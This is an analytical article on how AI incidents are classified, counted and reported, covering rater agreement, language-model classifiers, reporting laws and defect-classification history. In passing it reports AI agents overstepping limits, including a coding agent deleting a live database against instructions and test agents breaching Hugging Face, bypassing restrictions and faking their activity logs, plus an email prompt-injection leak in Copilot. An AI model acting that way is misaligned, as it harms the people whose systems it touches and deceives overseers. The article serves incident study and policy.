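Insiders with good records can agree closely about AI incidents. At Microsoft, Ranganathan and colleagues sorted their 156 incidents by cause into four classes. Two people first classified a pilot sample, discussed their differences and improved the rules. Five engineers then each classified a share of the incidents, and the researchers compared 31 of their labels with a second, independent set. Kappa was 0.89, which probably means only two of the 31 labels differed. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Paul and Nandy reported a similar kappa of 0.84 for their 150 incidents,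 all of which had a documented root cause.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 incidents into six classes. An engineer at Meta, who saw only the definitions and the descriptions, classified a sample of 20 and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Two people who disagree on 14% of such incidents in the long run would still match on 20 in a row about one time in 20. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written one of the related papers that *Evaluation Blindness* discusses, so the two may have thought about failures in similar ways. People new to the subject might agree less.

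The classes also overlap in a way that the matching answers don't show. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. The engineer noticed that they fit "model drift" by mechanism and "safety and compliance" by consequence. Both raters classified them by consequence, but a third person could reasonably have gone by mechanism. With separate fields for type and impact, raters could record both.

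People who classify incidents from public reports seem to agree more about harm than about what failed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for failure modes. The poor agreement on ODC's impact field is consistent with this, because a news story usually describes what happened to a child, while a short defect report may not show whether a customer would have trouble installing the product.

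### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify thousands of reports quickly, as the MIT tracker's model does when it rates severity. Researchers usually test such a model by comparing its labels with people's. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify how organisations and authorities responded to AI incidents. The model assigned up to five of 32 labels to each of 6,893 records. Two people then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

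Because each record could have several labels, the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. For example, if one person chose "investigation", "lawsuit" and "compensation" and another chose "investigation", "lawsuit" and "feature removed", they would share two of four distinct labels. The index would be 0.5, even though two-thirds of each person's labels match. A Jaccard index is therefore not comparable with a kappa of the same size.

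| Comparison | Jaccard index | Kappa | Records with identical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 0.66 | 0.76 | 81 of 300 |
| Model and first person | 0.76 | 0.84 | 145 of 300 |
| Model and second person | 0.81 | 0.88 | 165 of 300 |

The model's classifications matched each person's more closely than the two people's matched each other. This could happen if the model usually picks the class that people would most often choose, and each person sometimes picks another. If each person does so in a different 15% of cases, the model will match each of them 85% of the time, but they will match each other only about 70% of the time. The most common choice could still be wrong, and Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that every classification is correct.

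The overall figures also hide weak agreement on some classes. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa between the two people was only 0.17. The people and the model all worked from lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had already extracted from news articles, so comparing their labels could not reveal actions missed during extraction. In a separate check, another model compared 375 extracted statements with the articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful.

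Tests of automated classifiers can also be too easy if they reuse the incidents on which the classifier was developed. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers recorded which work tasks were involved in 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.89. They settled their differences and then compared a language model's answers with the agreed labels, which gave a kappa of 0.76. After they refined the model's instructions, kappa rose to 0.97 on the same incidents. The model may have improved, but some of the gain could come from instructions that happen to suit those incidents, and only a test on new incidents could show how much. Bajaj's keyword-based classifier matched 49 of 50 labels on the incidents used to develop it, and Bajaj says that this does not show how well it would work on others.

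Agreement was much lower in a larger study of security risks. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models vote on the class of 6,639 incidents. A reviewer then chose a class for 1,200 of them from the text alone, looked at the models' votes, and made a final decision. The reviewer's first choice differed from the models' consensus for 75% of these incidents, and the final decision differed for 46% (553 incidents). These rates do not apply to the whole collection, because the 1,200 incidents had a different mix of classes.

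Accuracy varied greatly between classes. The models were right an estimated 93% of the time when they assigned "prompt injection", but only 13% of the time when they assigned "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical representations that software uses to search text. They often confused embedding weaknesses with data or model poisoning. An analyst could therefore make some use of the raw count for prompt injection, but almost none of the count for embedding weaknesses.

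Some incidents fit several classes. A fake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI, or as an attack that uses video to get past a safeguard. Lambros and Wilson attribute this confusion to the classes themselves, so a better model could not fix it. About 38% of the 1,200 incidents fit none of the 20 classes. One model they later tested separately recognised only about half of these, so a classifier needs training in when to answer "none of these" as well as the option to do so.

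### Consistent labels can still be wrong

People can agree on a class and still be wrong. Ten people who see the screenshot in which the shop's assistant invents a 60-day refund rule could all blame the model's training and miss the software that discards the policy. A firm rule, such as choosing the first cause mentioned, as Ranganathan and colleagues do, can also make labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

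Agreement after a discussion is even weaker evidence that the classes are clear. In Vetro' and colleagues' study, two raters completely disagreed about nine defects, but about only one after a meeting. The meeting may have improved the labels, but the same raters could disagree just as often about the next set of defects. Researchers should therefore calculate kappa from the labels raters chose before discussing them.

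Seeing a model's answer can influence people in the same way. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer initially disagreed with the models on roughly 900 of the 1,200 incidents, but on only 553 after seeing their votes. The reviewer may have noticed details they had overlooked, or may have deferred to the models in doubtful cases. The reviewer was also one of the paper's authors, and nobody else checked the decisions, so the estimates of the models' accuracy depend heavily on one person's judgment.

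Classifications from several models are not necessarily independent. If three models each misclassify 20% of reports and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong on only 10.4% of reports. But if the same misleading words cause all three to fail on the same reports, the majority will be wrong on 20%, and those wrong votes will be unanimous. Models that learned from similar text could easily share such mistakes.

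A better test of accuracy would use flaws whose causes investigators have established by experiment. Raters would see only the original report, and researchers would compare their answers with the known cause. Such flaws are still rare and may be easier to explain than most, but even a few dozen could show which classes people and models consistently get wrong.

### How mislabelling distorts a trend

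Mistakes in individual labels do not simply cancel out when an analyst counts many reports. Suppose that 80% of reports about privacy flaws receive the label "privacy", but so do 10% of all other reports. Between one year and the next, the true share of privacy flaws doubles from 10% to 20%. With 1,000 reports each year, the counts would be:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that really concern privacy | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
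| Privacy reports with the label | 80 | 160 |
| Other reports with the label | 90 | 80 |
| All reports with the label | 170 (17%) | 240 (24%) |

The share appears to rise from 17% to 24%, so a doubling looks like an increase of about 41%. In the first year, 89% of all 1,000 reports are correctly labelled as privacy or not, but more than half of those labelled "privacy" concern something else. An analyst would need roughly two and a half times as many reports to detect the smaller apparent change as reliably as the true one.

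Labels for rare classes are the most likely to be wrong. If only 1% of reports really concerned privacy, the same error rates would put the privacy label on 10.7% of all reports, and only about one in 13 of those labels would be right. This is one way a class can have accuracy as low as the 13% for embedding weaknesses, even if the classifier rarely puts a report in it by mistake.

If the analyst knows the error rates, they can correct the counts:

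true share = (observed share − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)

This turns 17% back into 10%, and 24% back into 20%. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If 12% of other reports had received the label instead of 10%, an observed share of 17% would mean a true share of only about 7%. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate correction that accounts for this uncertainty, and the plausible ranks for many of their classes span ten or more places. They had no direct accuracy checks for the 342 incidents from a public collection of AI harms, so they relied on a broad assumption for those.

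Labelling errors that change over time can create a trend where none exists. If the true share stayed at 10% but the proportion of other reports wrongly labelled "privacy" rose from 10% to 18%, the observed share would again rise from 17% to 24%. A new language model or a new member of staff could cause this. An organisation could detect it by reclassifying the same set of old reports, with the old labels hidden, whenever it changes its classifier or its staff. If the share of privacy labels rises in the old reports too, at least part of the apparent trend comes from the labelling.

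Mislabelling also affects comparisons between fields. If mistakes in one field are unrelated to mistakes in the other, they usually make a connection between a trigger and a type look weaker than it is. But if a rater assumes that all privacy leaks come from training data, and fills in the type accordingly, the records will show a strong connection created by that assumption. One precaution is to have different people fill in the two fields for a sample of reports, without seeing each other's answers, and check whether the connection remains.

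## Comparing reports across developers and over the years

Two developers' totals can be hard to compare even if every analyst chooses the same classes. One developer might count complaints while the other counts faults, the law might require only one of them to report, or one might have changed its list of classes last year.

### When two reports describe the same flaw

A practical test of whether two reports describe the same flaw is whether a single repair would fix both problems. Suppose the shop, the airline and the phone company each wrote their own software, and all three programs discard the instructions first. Each company has to repair its own program, so there are three flaws of the same type. If they had all bought the same assistant from one supplier, the supplier could repair it once, and there would be one flaw in three products. Computer security makes the same distinction,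 with CVE records for individual flaws and CWE entries for types of flaw.

The test is harder to apply to a flaw in a model, because the developer may correct the next version while other companies keep using the old one, and the next version may have the same problem for a different reason. Analysts should probably keep one record for the flaw and list every version and product in which somebody has reproduced it. If nobody knows whether a later model's problem has the same cause, the analyst should open a second record and link the two as "possibly the same". Merging them too early could hide a flaw that still needs repair, while wrongly separating them only inflates the count until somebody corrects it.

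This works only if reports, incidents and flaws have separate records:

| Record | What it describes | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | What one person sent, in that person's words | The customer's screenshot and date |
| Incident | One event in which somebody was harmed | The shop refuses to pay on day 50 |
| Flaw | What is wrong, and which products and versions have it | The software discards the policy first |

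Suppose the three companies did buy the same assistant, and 40 customers report a total of 25 separate losses. The total could be 40 reports, 25 incidents, 3 affected products or 1 flaw. Staff who answer complaints need the number of reports, and the supplier's programmers need the number of flaws. It must also be possible to link one incident to several flaws, since the hacking tests of 2026 each involved one flaw in the test environment and another in the model.

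Follow-up reports can inflate the count too. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving the first report of an incident give it a number, which the reporter quotes in every later report about that incident.

### How the Agent Incident Registry counts

The Agent Incident Registry collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news stories. Identifiers, quotations, companies, dates and titles were compared to find duplicates, and a curator checked every proposed match. This left 487 records, each with a permanent number. The registry also kept a list of every merge so that other people can check the decisions.

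An attack campaign gets one record no matter how many victims it had. A vulnerability and a later campaign that exploits it share a record, unless the campaign has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

A record can therefore describe either a flaw or an incident. In one incident, in July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data revealed a flaw, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry marks the Replit harm as "realized" and the Copilot leak as "demonstrated", so readers can separate them. However, the total of 487 counts flaws and incidents together. Separate, linked records for each would be more precise, but public sources seldom contain enough detail to fill them in.

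Every record needs a retrievable source and a quotation that supports it. The curators set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. They also had to consider the agent's role, autonomy and access to tools, how the event began and what happened to any safeguards, and mark anything the source did not establish as missing. Requiring these fields exposed gaps that it could not fill, because the sources gave no outcome for the safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for access to tools is "unknown" in all of them.

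### What the law makes developers report

Legal definitions affect which cases reach the authorities in the first place. These are the main rules for AI developers in the EU and three US states:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
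| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, with essentially the same definition | 72 hours |

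SB 53 took effect in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the New York and Illinois laws will take effect at the beginning of 2027.

A critical safety incident has to fit one of four categories, and the first three require actual harm. The first covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but only if it injures or kills somebody. The theft of a company's most powerful model would not have to be reported under this category if nobody was hurt. The second covers loss of control that injures or kills somebody. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

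These laws cover only developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, so the shop in the refund example would not have to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York for defining such models by the money and computing power used to train them, arguing that risk depends more on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They add that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see what goes wrong. They want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

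### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had tested the case against the law in July. The first three categories did not apply because the breach caused no injury and little financial loss. For the fourth, each of these conditions would have to hold:

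- **The models deceived their developer.** This was arguable, because they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The deception happened outside a test designed to produce it.** This was also arguable. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not deception.
- **The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to establish, since the breach was far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

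The case for deception has since become stronger, because Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the breach has to meet every condition, and the third would still be in doubt.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot judge deception or catastrophic risk before an investigation, even though a report is meant to supply the information for that judgment. In effect, the law requires the developer to classify the flaw before deciding whether to report it. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every security incident at an AI company. This concern is fair, because too many minor reports could overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring short notices if the rules cover a wide range of events and detailed disclosures if they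 cover a narrow one.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The EU's AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test.

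According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the state definition by 30 November. An analyst who had only the reports that state law requires might therefore count no breakouts in 2026, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, but the evidence of these breakouts came from voluntary disclosure.

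Voluntary disclosure can be slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

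1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

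The first two address the main gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed. The first would also bring the law closer to the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes near misses. The fifth would help investigators most with root causes, because they can't test an explanation if the logs are gone. The last goes beyond the EU rules, which don't require developers to share lessons routinely with one another.

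Wider rules would also make the yearly counts harder to compare. If California adopted the first two recommendations, the number of reports could rise from almost none to dozens in a year, even if AI had become no more dangerous. To keep the years comparable, the state could record whether each new report would have met the old definition.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a new law, signed in September, for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. Twelve days later, Fischer and Presta still described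 California's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

### What counts can show without a total

NASA warns that its voluntary aviation reports cannot show how often problems occur or establish a stable trend. The reason is that the number of reports depends on more than the number of problems:

reports = uses × failures per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose an assistant has 10 million conversations in a year and fails in one of every 1,000. Users notice 20% of the 10,000 failures and report 5% of those, which produces 100 reports. The next year, the assistant has 20 million conversations and fails in one of every 2,000, so there are again 10,000 failures. Users again notice 20%, but a new button makes reporting easier and they report 15% of those. The developer receives 300 reports, three times as many as the year before, even though the assistant's failure rate has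 halved.

A developer knows how many conversations its model had and can check a random sample to estimate how many failures people notice. An outside database usually has neither number.

*The Agent Incident Registry* shows that comparing rates of harm can mislead when the records come from different kinds of sources. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap does not show that autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely, because the assistant records came mostly from security disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve actual harm. These sources supplied 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. After adjusting for this difference across its whole catalogue, the registry reports shares of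 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. Some groups in the adjustment had only one or two records, so it does not show that autonomy has no effect on harm.

The choice of sources also affects how common harm appears to be. Actual harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, but the share rises to 31% without the records from a single security research website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

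Some conclusions are still possible. One well-documented report proves that a flaw exists, and reports of 50 distinct incidents prove that at least 50 occurred. If several reports share a trigger, testers can try it, even if it is rare. If a developer's tests never include that trigger, they have a gap regardless of how many incidents occurred in total.

Changes in the ratio between two classes can also be informative. Suppose people report 10% of failures in long conversations and 30% of tool failures. If there are 1,000 of each, there will be 100 and 300 reports. If failures in long conversations double the next year, there will be 200 and 300. The ratio of reports is wrong in both years, but it doubles from 1:3 to 2:3, just as the true ratio doubles from 1:1 to 2:1. It would still double if people also became twice as likely to report everything, because the counts would be 400 and 600.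 But the change would be misleading if something, such as a news story about long conversations, made people more likely to report only one kind of failure.

### What official forms ask about cause and impact

Three bodies have designed influential report forms or frameworks. The European Commission has published templates for the AI Act, the OECD has proposed a common framework with 29 criteria, and Dixon and Frase have proposed the components of a mandatory system for CSET. Sidhu and colleagues found that they differ most on cause:

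| Source | Cause | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | What went wrong and the likely cause at first; the definitive root cause in the final report | Main kinds of harm, with a narrow focus on users |
| OECD | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error; failures in the data, model or system | Main kinds of harm to a wider range of groups, such as children, trade unions and businesses |
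| CSET | Detailed categories from the start | Main kinds of harm, plus how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it and whether people had a choice about using the system |

Sidhu and colleagues don't mention a separate question about the trigger in any of them. The OECD's questions about how people were using the system probably come closest.

The Commission's approach is better suited to root causes, because people who file a report within days usually have to guess the cause. But if the final report describes the cause only in free text, somebody has to read and code it before comparing it with the OECD's categories. Those categories also overlap. In the refund example, a programmer's human error caused a failure at the system level, so two people could correctly choose different categories.

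Even simple facts may not be comparable between reports. The Commission's template includes an "end date" but does not formally define it. One company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day it compensated the last customer, so comparing how long their incidents lasted would be meaningless. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which would at least show which dates to trust.

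### One common scheme or several

A single scheme would let analysts add up reports from every developer. But a hospital wants to know which drug an assistant got wrong, while a bank wants to know which payment it sent. A scheme with enough detail for both would be too long for either, but a shorter one might not include what they need to know to make repairs.

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies instead of choosing one. Sidhu and colleagues also accept several taxonomies, but they hold that definitions must eventually agree because they create legal duties.

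Hosting several taxonomies works less well when most of them cover only some of the records, as in this database. If two taxonomies each covered a random 20% of a database, only about 4% of the records would have labels from both. An analyst comparing causes in one with harms in the other could use only that 4%.

A reasonable compromise is a small core set of fields that everyone fills in, with more specific classes that each organisation adds. The core could include the system and version, the date, whether harm occurred, the broad kind of harm, the broad trigger, whether there was an attacker, and the faulty component if known. A hospital could then divide "physical harm" into wrong doses and missed diagnoses. As long as each local class fits inside exactly one core class, anyone can automatically convert the hospital's records to the core classes.

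Organisations that already have a scheme would need to publish a mapping, a table that shows which core class each of their classes corresponds to. This is how some of the Agent Incident Registry's pathway families might map to the candidate triggers for AI:

| Registry's pathway family | Candidate trigger | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Third-party content | Yes |
| Direct prompt injection | Unusual input | Yes |
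| Physical environment | Unusual input, or tool or environment failure | Check each record |
| No-adversary autonomous action | Cannot be determined from the class | No |

The first two rows convert automatically, but someone has to reread the records in the others because a mapping cannot recover a distinction that the original scheme never made. The mapping should flag these rows, since assigning all their records to the nearest class would create a false pattern.

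The registry's makers have published their own mapping of its records to OWASP's ten main risks for AI agents. They wrote a rule for each risk, stored the reason for every assignment and marked 36 records as outside OWASP's scope. The other 451 records received 964 codes in total, and 350 have more than one. Giving a record several codes makes it easy to find every record about, say, stolen credentials, but the mapping is less useful for comparing how common the risks are, because an event that fits three risks counts three times. Rules assigned all the codes for 175 of the records, and nobody has checked those codes independently.

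### Changing the classes without losing the trend

Any scheme for classifying AI flaws will need new classes. Suppose analysts begin with "long context" as a trigger and later learn that models also fail when users reveal information gradually, even in short conversations. In the second year they add "gradual information" as a class and assign it to 16% of that year's reports. A chart would show this trigger rising from 0% to 16%, though it may have been just as common the year before.

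To find out, the analysts could take 200 of the first year's 1,000 reports at random and classify them again under the new scheme:

| Class in the first year | Reports in the first year | Relabelled sample | Now "gradual information" | Estimate for the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | 300 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 120 |
| All other classes | 700 | 140 | 7 (5%) | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 31 | 155 |

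The new class would have covered about 15.5% of the first year's reports, so there was probably little or no increase. The analysts needed to sample every old class, because looking only at "long context" would have missed 35 of the estimated 155 reports. The estimate is rough because, with a sample of 60, the true share of long-context reports that belong in the new class could easily be from 28% to 52%.

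Each label should include the version number of the scheme that produced it. Otherwise, if the definition of "long context" changes from one year to the next, someone who combines reports from both years cannot tell which definition a label uses. The owners of a scheme could release changes together once a year so that they interrupt trends less often, though an urgent new kind of failure might justify an earlier release.

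Relabelling depends on the original text. The registry keeps the detailed wording of how each event began and uses fixed rules to sort it into eight families. If its makers change the families, they can apply new rules to the old wording. They may well need to, since 113 of the 487 records are in the "other" family. But the text must contain the relevant fact, and the kettle customer's screenshot doesn't show how long the conversation was. Developers should therefore keep basic measurements, such as the number of turns and the model's version, even when no current class uses them.

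### Confidential reports and shared causes

The root cause of a flaw is often the most useful part of a report for other developers, but also the part a company least wants to publish. A full account might reveal how the company trains its models, embarrass it in front of customers or help attackers exploit a flaw that other developers have not fixed.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill's digest on the law firm Sidley's website. The Office of Emergency Services has to send a report to the Governor and the Legislature, but other developers may not learn enough from it to check their own systems. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the office can also recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, even if they do not require a report to California. California's figures could then omit some incidents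 that companies reported elsewhere.

The case for confidentiality is that companies will be more candid. The Commission also reassures companies using its template for general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

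However, a confidential report helps only the people who can read it. Arnold and Llerena argue that producing the information is most of the burden, so governments should share it with whoever can use it. They criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on companies' assessments of their internal AI use. They also value public scrutiny, because many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors.

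Companies can also share information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would exclude a flaw such as an AI system inventing a refund rule, even if many companies had the same flaw. It is also unclear how the companies have used the agreement.

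Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would protect the companies, but if they removed the details themselves, nobody could tell whether two reports described the same flaw. A trusted body should receive the full reports first, merge the duplicates and give each flaw a number. It could then publish each flaw's type, trigger, impact and root cause, and how certain the cause is, without naming the company.

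This still wouldn't guarantee anonymity. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and readers could often guess which one had a flaw from its date and an unusual trigger. The body could delay publication, leave out the date or use a broader class for rare causes. A cause such as "tests covered only short conversations" reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models, and every other developer can learn from it what to check. A cause such as a particular reward in training is more sensitive, and the body might have to describe it only as "a reward encouraged the behaviour" until other developers had looked for the same fault.

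## What defect classification achieved in software companies

Publishing a flaw's root cause helps other developers only if they then check their own systems. Software companies have had similar trouble using reports to prevent defects, even when every report was their own. For classification to prevent defects, people have to assign the classes, notice a pattern and change how they work, and the change has to be effective. Many published accounts describe a pattern, and several describe a change that followed, but there is much less evidence that defects then became rarer.

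### Changes that followed from a pattern

IBM's storage division used ODC on 35 projects. Programmers and testers classified the defects, and a separate team analysed them and advised each project. Messmore reports that the division, for the first time, delayed a product's release because the ODC data showed that testing was unfinished. On another project, staff recorded 288 defects between design review and system test. Function test revealed many simple assignment errors that reviewers could have caught by reading the code, so the team scheduled more review time for the next release.

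A third project came closest to showing a result. Early ODC data confirmed that its design handled error recovery badly. The developers did extra testing, and the formal tests then found very few defects. But the project had also dropped a troublesome part of the release, which might have lowered the count anyway.

Messmore does not compare these projects with similar ones that did not use ODC. The figures in the division's quality plans, such as a 50% reduction in checking defects, are targets. Messmore also had a stake in the outcome, because Messmore's job had been to promote ODC and, before it, a long series of other quality programmes.

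*Improving software testing via ODC* (Butcher, Munro and Kratschmer, 2002) describes three more IBM cases. A team with a mature product used ODC to choose tests that might reduce the number of defects customers found. Another project identified weak areas in its system test, and the third was a very small team whose testing was inadequate. Chillarege lists this paper among ODC case studies and mentions that ODC training courses also use several unpublished ones, which outsiders cannot check.

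The telecommunications company Lucent made defect analysis routine. Leszak, Perry and Stoll (2002) studied defects from one release of a network product with about 900,000 lines of code. They chose the defects at random, which avoids studying only the memorable ones. *A case study in root cause defect analysis*, about the same study, reports that new projects then had to record this analysis for every major defect. This requirement suggests that someone at Lucent found the method worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the method prevented defects.

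Lutz and Mikulski used ODC at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates spacecraft for NASA, to classify 199 critical anomalies from seven spacecraft (*Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, 2004). The anomalies included near misses and cases where the software only surprised its operators. The most common correction, made in 61 cases, was to change procedures or documentation rather than software. In 41 cases staff wrote or updated a procedure, and in another 17 a procedure existed but nobody had used it. Lutz and Mikulski suggested that future missions check their procedures against a list of situations that had required new ones.

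The researchers also found that engineers often changed the software when hardware failed, because nobody could reach the spacecraft to repair it, so the correction didn't show what had broken. The patterns barely changed when the researchers added more spacecraft to their first three, which suggests the patterns were probably not specific to one mission. But the study does not show whether later missions had fewer anomalies.

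### The cost of classifying a defect

Estimates of the cost vary mainly because they include different work:

| Case | Staff time per defect | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| ODC, according to Chillarege | About 4 minutes, or 2 with practice | Choosing the classes, after 8 hours of training |
| Hewlett-Packard's scheme | 1 to 2 minutes | Choosing the classes, once engineers know them |
| Spacecraft anomalies | 4 to 12 minutes | Two analysts' separate choices, and their checks of each other's |
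| ODC workshop at Hewlett-Packard | About 43 minutes | Three hours for each of 22 engineers, divided by 93 defects |

Chillarege says that ODC reduces the time needed for root cause analysis from an hour per defect to about four minutes. The hour produces an explanation of the defect, while the four minutes produce only its classes, so the two times are not directly comparable.

Interpreting the results can take more work than choosing the classes. Huber estimates that ODC often needs at least one full-time person, whereas a team of ten engineers can use Hewlett-Packard's scheme with about 60 hours of work in total. These estimates mostly compare continuous use of ODC with a single workshop. A one-off ODC workshop at Hewlett-Packard took only 66 hours of engineers' time for a team twice as large. IBM's storage division had coordinators who worked only on ODC, plus volunteers in each project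 who worked on it alongside their usual jobs.

### Classes that fit the product badly

By 2008, no defect classification scheme had become a basic tool in software projects, according to Wagner's *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited*. Wagner often saw companies classify only a defect's impact or severity. The paper is a short position paper based on earlier research, not a survey of companies, but its explanations are plausible. Several case studies had found general defect types hard to use without adapting them to the product, and researchers didn't know which fields were necessary or what distribution of types to expect.

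Another problem was that few schemes connected defects to the qualities a company wanted, a complaint Vetro' and colleagues also make. A manager who wants a more reliable product may not know what to do about a rise in "assignment" defects.

*An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) describes how researchers dealt with poorly fitting defect classes at a Bosch unit that makes electronic controls for petrol engines. ODC's types mainly describe defects in code, but Bosch also wanted to classify defects in its function specifications, which differ from ordinary design documents. The researchers asked a few developers what they correct in a specification when they fix a defect. They turned the answers into classes, with definitions and examples from Bosch, and asked a larger group to look for gaps and overlaps. They dropped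 a class for defects that arose while engineers developed the concept, because developers found these hard to identify.

To test the scheme, the person responsible for the new classes reclassified 68 defects that developers had already classified. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65, and the disagreements were mostly about three classes, whose definitions Bosch could then improve. The researchers also split the function reviews into two equal groups and compared the defects found in each. The shares of nine classes differed by 3 percentage points or less between the groups, but the share of a tenth class differed by 8 points. A similar change after a new practice is introduced could therefore be due to chance.

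Three types of defect often escaped the reviews, so Bosch changed its review process. Because the pilot was still under way, Freimut and colleagues could not yet show that fewer defects escaped. They also had to keep most of the data confidential, so outsiders cannot check the pattern.

Local classes make results harder to compare, even within one company. Another Bosch study, *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, classified 588 defects from 4.5 years of an automotive project using a scheme made specifically for requirements.

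### Data nobody reads and findings nobody owns

A software-testing group at Hewlett-Packard sponsored the ODC workshop to learn how to find defects faster. People read the results but could not use them. The trigger data mostly matched what the testers already knew about how they tested. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the engineers liked having developers and testers analyse the same defects together, but almost everyone felt that the workshop had missed its most important objectives.

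Huber believes that Hewlett-Packard's own scheme would have done better, because an extension of it links each type of defect to a kind of test. This is a prediction, since the defects were classified under that scheme after the workshop, and Huber reports no changes that resulted from the classification.

In other companies, the data may go unread. Chillarege and colleagues warned in 1992 that people would dislike classifying defects if they did not understand what the data was for. Motorola's engineers later lost interest when nobody acted on the results.

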